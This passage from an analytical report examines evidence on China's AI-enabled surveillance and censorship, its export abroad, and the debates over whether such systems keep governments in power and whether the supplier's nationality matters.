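The salon summary also claims, without giving a source, that AI in China can censor a million posts in less than a second. Accuracy matters more than speed in judging how much better a language model is than a list of banned words, but neither Weber nor the summary gives figures for how often each method misses a critical post or deletes a harmless one.

More recent accounts reach similar conclusions. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Nathan Law (2026) describes a system that spans the public and private domains and that powerful AI now enables. He covers its limitations as well as its strengths. In the July 2026 round-up in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026), the Chinese human rights group HRIC noted that Chinese models still reflected political restrictions and that the authorities were developing new monitoring tools. China launched a global AI alliance that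 month, and HRIC raised the concern that the restrictions might influence AI systems elsewhere.

### How business data can serve the party

City brains and language models both need large amounts of data, and much of it comes from companies. Hoffman, then an analyst at ASPI, argued that the risk depends on everyone who can access the data, as well as on why a company collected it. A smart electricity meter gives a household an accurate bill, but the police can use the same readings to look for unusual activity that might indicate an "illegal" gathering.

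She thought the debate about Huawei was too narrow because it concentrated on espionage. Ordinary bulk data collection can help the party even if nobody steals a secret, since it improves facial recognition, voice recognition and the analysis of public opinion. Chinese companies have little power to refuse because Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work.

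Hoffman's main case is GTCOM, a translation and data company that the party's Central Propaganda Department controls. GTCOM said it gathered material in more than 65 languages and collected 2 to 3 petabytes a year, which Hoffman compares to 20 billion photos on Facebook. Its director of big data said the company would in the future be able to search images for requested faces to support state security. Hoffman concedes that it is unclear how all this information will be used. She also reports that in 2018 Zimbabwe agreed to send its citizens' biometric data to the Chinese firm CloudWalk, which wanted to improve its recognition of different ethnic groups. The deal is often cited, but she says in a note that she does not know whether it went ahead.

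Her evidence about foreign companies is stronger. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Airbnb shared user data with Chinese officials, that the officials asked for more in 2019, and that an executive had resigned over the matter. In 2020 American prosecutors accused a Zoom employee of passing user information to Chinese security officials and ending calls about the Tiananmen massacre. These cases show officials seeking data and sometimes getting it, but not that footage from a camera network abroad reached Beijing, as Walker's 2025 remark about "siphoning off" data would require.

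Hoffman also gives an example of a technical standard, which Walker's argument about such standards lacks. GA/T1334 is a 2015 Chinese standard for facial recognition in security systems, and its drafters included police departments and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. She describes it as one of the standards that provide fields for a person's nationality and ethnicity. It applies within China, so it is an example of what Walker fears other countries might adopt, not of what they have adopted.

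### Eighty countries and the cost of changing supplier

Weber writes that Chinese AI surveillance systems have spread to more than eighty countries. Walker gave the same figure to Congress that month, and NED repeated it after the salon but applied it to "surveillance and censorship technologies". Feldstein had already used the figure in 2022, citing a 2020 paper by the political scientist Sheena Greitens, while Weber cites a 2023 paper by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues. The figure therefore can't be used to show that exports grew between 2020 and 2025.

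Such counts are also uncertain. In another paper, Greitens (2020) noted that Huawei's own count was two to five times as high as those of Western analysts. She thought the true number was somewhere in between, because companies like to exaggerate their popularity.

Weber, citing JVSG, a company that sells video surveillance software, reports that Hikvision and Dahua together had about 34 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras in the first three fiscal quarters of 2024. Feldstein had put their share at "nearly 40 percent" in 2022. Because the two figures come from different sources, they do not establish a decline, but they also give no sign of growing dominance.

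Weber expects many buyers to stay with Chinese suppliers because equipment from one company does not work with another's, so a city changing suppliers may have to replace much of its system. Kuala Lumpur imported the first city brain from Alibaba in 2018, mainly to manage traffic, and Malaysia has since extended its cooperation with China to digital twins. Weber thinks many Chinese smart-city projects abroad will become city brains through upgrades, which would not require a new public decision to buy a surveillance system.

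Lock-in is not unique to Chinese suppliers, and a government with enough money can get out of it. Britain, for example, announced in 2023 that it would remove Chinese-linked cameras from sensitive government sites. Weber's example of a new product combines Chinese and American technology. It is a system for searching large amounts of video quickly, which the Chinese company Lenovo announced for Barcelona officials in November 2024 and which runs on software from the American company Nvidia.

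### Technologies further off

Weber's report also covers three other technologies, which are at very different stages. Employers already use wearable devices that read brain activity to monitor fatigue, and a court in Xiamen has held trials in virtual reality. Police use of brainwave readers in interrogations, which a researcher at a Chinese police university examined in 2023, is still a proposal, and Weber calls the current non-surgical devices very inaccurate. No quantum computer could break common encryption when he wrote, but he cites an estimate that one might do so in the early 2030s. This matters now because some governments are believed to be storing encrypted messages to read later. China's digital currency, the e-CNY, is already available, and its accounts are tied to phone numbers, so the authorities can trace payments to individuals. But most Chinese consumers have stayed with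 WeChat Pay and Alipay, and the Google Play version of the e-CNY app had just over ten thousand downloads. The report warns that the currency's design could let the state cut off a dissident's spending, but it doesn't describe this as regular practice.

### What the reports recommend

| Report | Main evidence | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 2021 | Chinese laws, party statements, technical standards, company material and press reports | Teach people about data risks; bring civil society into standards bodies; build a public database of risks in technology supply chains |
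| Feldstein, 2022 | An index from public sources, with two campaigners' first-hand accounts | Binding rules and impact assessments; oversight bodies; a permanent international forum on surveillance |
| Weber, 2025 | Earlier research, some of it his own, with company announcements and press reports | Track Chinese exports in one place; ban real-time police access to brain data; develop privacy-preserving technology; adopt quantum-resistant encryption |

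All three authors want civil society to help write the rules, and Hoffman and Weber also want democracies to be more active in the bodies that set technical standards. Feldstein would start by changing how democracies' own police forces and companies behave. His proposed forum would exclude Clearview AI, an American firm that built facial recognition software from photos on social media, as well as governments such as Egypt's and Pakistan's. Weber gives more attention to slowing China down, for instance through export controls on quantum computers, and to offering other countries an alternative.

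Feldstein's advice is the most useful for a city about to buy cameras. He recommends assessing a system's effect on human rights before the police deploy it. He also endorses a proposal by the campaign group Privacy International to write transparency, oversight and redress into contracts with suppliers. If Weber is right about lock-in, a city should insist on these terms before its first purchase, while it can still choose another supplier.

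## Where analysts disagree about exported surveillance technology

Weber expects Chinese surveillance systems to keep spreading. How much that matters depends on questions analysts disagree about: whether the systems work outside China, who drives the trade, whether the systems keep governments in power, and whether it makes a difference who built them.

### Can China's methods work elsewhere?

In 2019 the analysts Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that China's methods were too expensive to spread far. According to Weber, they thought most regimes could not afford large-scale imports of the equipment behind China's AI surveillance and its national internet filter, the Great Firewall. They thought it would be cheaper to copy Russia, which relied more on restrictive laws and on intimidating internet companies.

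Weber answers that even very poor authoritarian governments, such as Zimbabwe's and Uganda's, have found money for advanced equipment. Chinese companies offer free trials, subsidies keep their prices low, and the Chinese state finances some purchases. He cites Ecuador's oil-backed deal as an example. These cases show that cost does not stop governments from buying. They are weaker evidence about scale, the original objection, because a government that can afford cameras for its capital may still be unable to watch the whole country.

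Newer evidence partly supports each side. In September 2025, internal files leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes a commercial version of the Great Firewall. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) report that the files show exports to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, so cost has not kept this kind of equipment inside China.

Geedge's researchers were exploring how large language models could predict who might cause trouble by combining people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles. In 2024 they discussed "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run such models, and turned to simpler databases of known relationships. Benson and Goldstein, who want stricter American export controls, think existing controls slowed the work. They add that the system's accuracy is unclear and may disappoint its designers. If a Chinese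 supplier could not get enough computing power in 2024, its poorer foreign customers probably could not either, though the United States has since relaxed the controls.

Other sceptics think the obstacle is people rather than money, because China's system depends mainly on a well-organised network of police, security forces and informers, which a foreign government cannot import. Weber replies that China is not unusual in this respect. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 counting informers and part-time spies. China had about two million uniformed police a decade ago, roughly one for every 700 people. Iran's Basij, a paramilitary force, had an estimated one million members in a country of 89 million.

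This comparison is uneven because Weber's Chinese figure covers only uniformed officers, while the higher East German figure includes informers. His Chinese figure leaves out neighbourhood committees and local officials. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) consider these groups essential to the party's control. Other autocracies do have large security forces, but China's network is probably much denser than one person in 700.

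For countries without such forces, Weber points to training. Meiya Pico, a Chinese company that makes tools for extracting evidence from digital devices, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. His most striking example is Zambia, which Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes as "Partly Free". Zambia bought security equipment from Huawei, and Huawei engineers then helped officials get into opposition members' phones after the officials had failed on their own. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) cites *Wall Street Journal* reports of this kind from both Zambia and Uganda.

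The Zambian case supports Weber because the supplier provided the skill that the buyer lacked. It also supports the sceptics because the equipment was not enough, and the officials needed foreign engineers to work alongside them. Breaking into a few phones is also old-fashioned spying, which doesn't need AI.

Weber concedes that training may not make up for a weak security apparatus. In some countries with vast surveillance networks, he writes, the authorities store the data and use it "haphazardly and inefficiently" against particular people, rather than to draw conclusions about the population. This can still harm a journalist whom the police want to find, and Weber is right that a government can frighten its critics without matching China. But it falls well short of data-centric authoritarianism as he defines it, which depends on analysing data about everyone. To tell which description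 fits a given country, researchers would need records of the searches that police run on these systems. They would need to know how many people the police looked up, who they were, and what happened to them afterwards.

### Do sellers push the technology or do buyers want it?

Walker and Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar then at Cornell University, both submitted testimony for a May 2019 House Intelligence Committee hearing on China's digital authoritarianism, but they differed on what Beijing wanted. Weiss (2019) argued that China had made the world safer for autocracy without a determined effort to export its own form of government, and that its leadership mainly wanted to protect itself at home and abroad. China's heavy investment made surveillance cheaper for other authoritarian governments, but in her view this was "not the same thing as an intentional effort to remake other governments".

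Weiss thought local politics decided how a government used the equipment. In Ecuador, many people complained that the cameras did little about crime because there weren't enough staff to watch the footage or respond. The government that took office in 2017 began to investigate abuses of the system and invited the *New York Times* to look at its records. Weiss also worried that American efforts to oppose Chinese influence everywhere, as if China were waging an ideological crusade, could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

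Weber argues that Beijing would want these exports because they help friendly autocrats resist pressure to democratise, bring in foreign data, and make China's approach to the internet look normal. For example, he counts it as a win for China that Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia have pursued gateways that would send all international internet traffic through a point the government controls. These benefits are plausible, but they don't prove that Beijing is following a plan.

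The most systematic evidence on demand comes from Beraja and his co-authors, who are economists. They started from the sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index, then searched company websites and news reports for more deals. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. Of the hundred largest economies, China had sold to 83 and the United States to 57. That 83 is close to the "more than eighty countries" that Weber and Walker cite, but it includes any country with at least one deal in those 14 years, whether or not a system is now running there.

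Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to separate surveillance from trade in general. By that measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this pattern. The Chinese pattern is less dramatic in raw counts, with an average of 2.2 Chinese deals per autocracy or weak democracy and 1.6 per mature democracy.

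They then tested whether unrest in a given country and year made a Chinese deal more likely, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a deal in the same year, or 9 to 10 points with more controls. The margin of error is about as large as the estimate. They found no similar increase in deals in the years before or after the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States.

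This timing suggests that governments buy surveillance AI when they feel threatened. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, while Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI. This weakens the idea that the technology usually arrives as part of an aid package, and suggests that Ecuador's loan may not be typical.

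Still, the study does not rule out that Beijing promotes these sales. A Chinese official might offer help to a friendly government because it faces protests, and annual data cannot show which side approached the other first. The researchers say they could not test whether the Chinese state subsidises such sales for political reasons. Tender documents, loan files and losing bidders' prices would help test this.

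A third explanation is that much of the export industry may be a by-product of repression within China, which could lead to exports without a plan for other countries or a crisis in them. *AI-tocracy*, an earlier study of China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), examined facial recognition companies that won police contracts in places with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies were producing about 49 percent more software and had become three times as likely to start exporting. This explanation fits Weiss's account of China's motives better than Weber's.

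### Does AI surveillance keep governments in power?

*AI-tocracy* also has the best evidence that the technology works. According to ScienceBlog, the study covers 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras. Agencies that bought more of the software later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which suggests they were using it.

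Police buy the software where they already expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether it reduced later unrest. A simple comparison could make it look useless, or even harmful. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They found that weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures (administrative areas below the province) where the police had accumulated more AI. AI that other government agencies had bought made no such difference.

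This design supports a causal claim much better than any of the examples in the Forum's reports. But the unrest data comes from news reports, so if places with more police AI also censored local news more effectively, some of the apparent calm could be unreported unrest. The researchers say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI, only that the technology provides part of the state's power to coerce.

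Carrozza and colleagues are more doubtful. They agree that surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously, and that repression in Xinjiang has been on a new scale. But they point out that recorded dissent in China kept rising while digital control deepened. The 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. Unpaid wages and demolished homes still anger people, who can organise by word of mouth. They also suggest that constant surveillance may reduce trust in the government and so increase the discontent it is meant to contain.

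Their count comes from Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, which collects cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. One of the six authors, Kevin Slaten, leads research for the monitor, so the commentary is not an independent check on it. The monitor recorded 5,343 events in 2025, up from 3,704 in 2024, according to Freedom House's *Protests, censorship increase as labor disputes over unpaid wages reach new peak*.

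Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) then counted far fewer events in the second quarter than a year earlier. The count recovered slightly in the third quarter, according to 吳 (2026) in *中國「異見」遍地開花！*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

| Period | Recorded events | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
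| April to June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half between March and June compared with the year before the campaign. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the count is unreliable. If censorship can reduce recorded protest by nearly half, looser censorship or better searching could also increase it.

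Even a perfect count of protests could not show that surveillance had failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. If surveillance prevents a third of all protests but an economic slump doubles the number that people would otherwise hold, the total still rises by a third. Both the economists and the Oslo authors would then be right about what they measured.

The subject of the protests also matters. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of recorded events and homeowners led 27 percent. Construction sites accounted for more than half of the workers' protests. Slaten writes in Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* that many protests are about unpaid wages, unfinished housing or confiscated land. A government might tolerate hundreds of these disputes while using surveillance to stop a national opposition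 movement from forming. A count that gives a wage dispute the same weight as a march against the party can't show whether the government has succeeded.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. The trade study tracked whether autocracies and weak democracies later became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI than most during periods of high unrest, one did, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. The difference is only a few countries, and it may not be due to the cameras, since governments determined to stay in power may also buy other tools of control.

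A better test would follow cities that received the same system at different times for reasons unrelated to protest, such as a delayed delivery. It would also need a measure of protest that censors can't change, perhaps from leaked police records or confidential surveys.

### Does it matter who makes the technology?

Walker and Weber both emphasise the supplier. Weber accepts that people can abuse these technologies wherever they come from but, like Walker, thinks the risk is greater when they come from a country without real checks on power. He also describes a danger specific to Chinese suppliers. He expects police in countries like Thailand, which regularly hands Chinese dissidents over to Beijing, to use Chinese tools and training to find those dissidents, but he gives no example of police doing so.

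Other analysts think the danger lies in any government that can watch people without courts, legislators or journalists to restrain it. Feldstein's finding that democracies both buy and sell these tools gives this view some support, as does Weiss's argument that strong institutions can limit what technology does. Carrozza and colleagues note that buyers range from Myanmar's junta to elected governments in Indonesia and the Philippines. They think these buyers share a ruling elite's wish for more control, not an ideology. They see the greatest risk in countries that are becoming less democratic, where a ready-made system can quickly give the government powers that China took decades to build.

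The trade study allows a rough comparison of suppliers. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. The study found a decline of similar size, though much less certain, among those that bought American technology. It found no decline in mature democracies that bought from China. The authors do not claim that the purchases caused the decline, and think a government's decision to tighten control may lead to both. This makes the buyer's politics look more important than the supplier's nationality.

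Three of the 23 American companies in the study's data had voluntarily adopted sales restrictions by the time of writing. Google barred sales to all governments, Microsoft barred sales to police departments, and IBM restricted sales according to the type of regime.

The debate about sharp power includes a similar argument. When Justin Kempf of Democracy Paradox asked in 2026 whether democracies use sharp power too, Walker returned to his test of effects and manner. He said some people in democracies might be tempted to sideline opposing voices, which he found "deeply inadvisable". Kempf then noted that the Allies used propaganda during the Second World War, including British radio broadcasts meant to manipulate Germans, and asked whether democracies should now become more aggressive or hold to their existing values. Walker said they should both keep their values and take back the initiative.

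Defining sharp power by its effects makes the concept fair in principle, since a democracy that suppressed debate abroad would be using it too. But Walker did not name a democracy that had done so or say whether the wartime broadcasts would count. When he compared Radio Free Europe with China's state broadcaster CGTN, he also relied partly on who controls the editors, which describes the source rather than the effect. Editorial control is a sensible clue to how a broadcaster will behave, but a test based on effects would have to look at what each one broadcasts and what its audience loses or gains.

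If effects are the test, they should be the test for cameras too. A system that helps police hunt down the opposition does the same harm whether it comes from Shenzhen or California. Most such harm would not be sharp power, because it involves a government repressing its own people rather than a foreign state influencing them. The supplier's nationality matters for narrower dangers, chiefly that the company or its government could see the data or switch the system off. Benson and Goldstein raise the possibility of secret access in Chinese-built networks but say that the Geedge files do not show it happening. Independent engineers could look for it by monitoring what an installed system sends abroad. To find out whether Chinese systems also lead to more abuse by the governments that buy them, researchers would have to compare them with similar systems from other suppliers, in countries whose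 courts and press are about equally strong.
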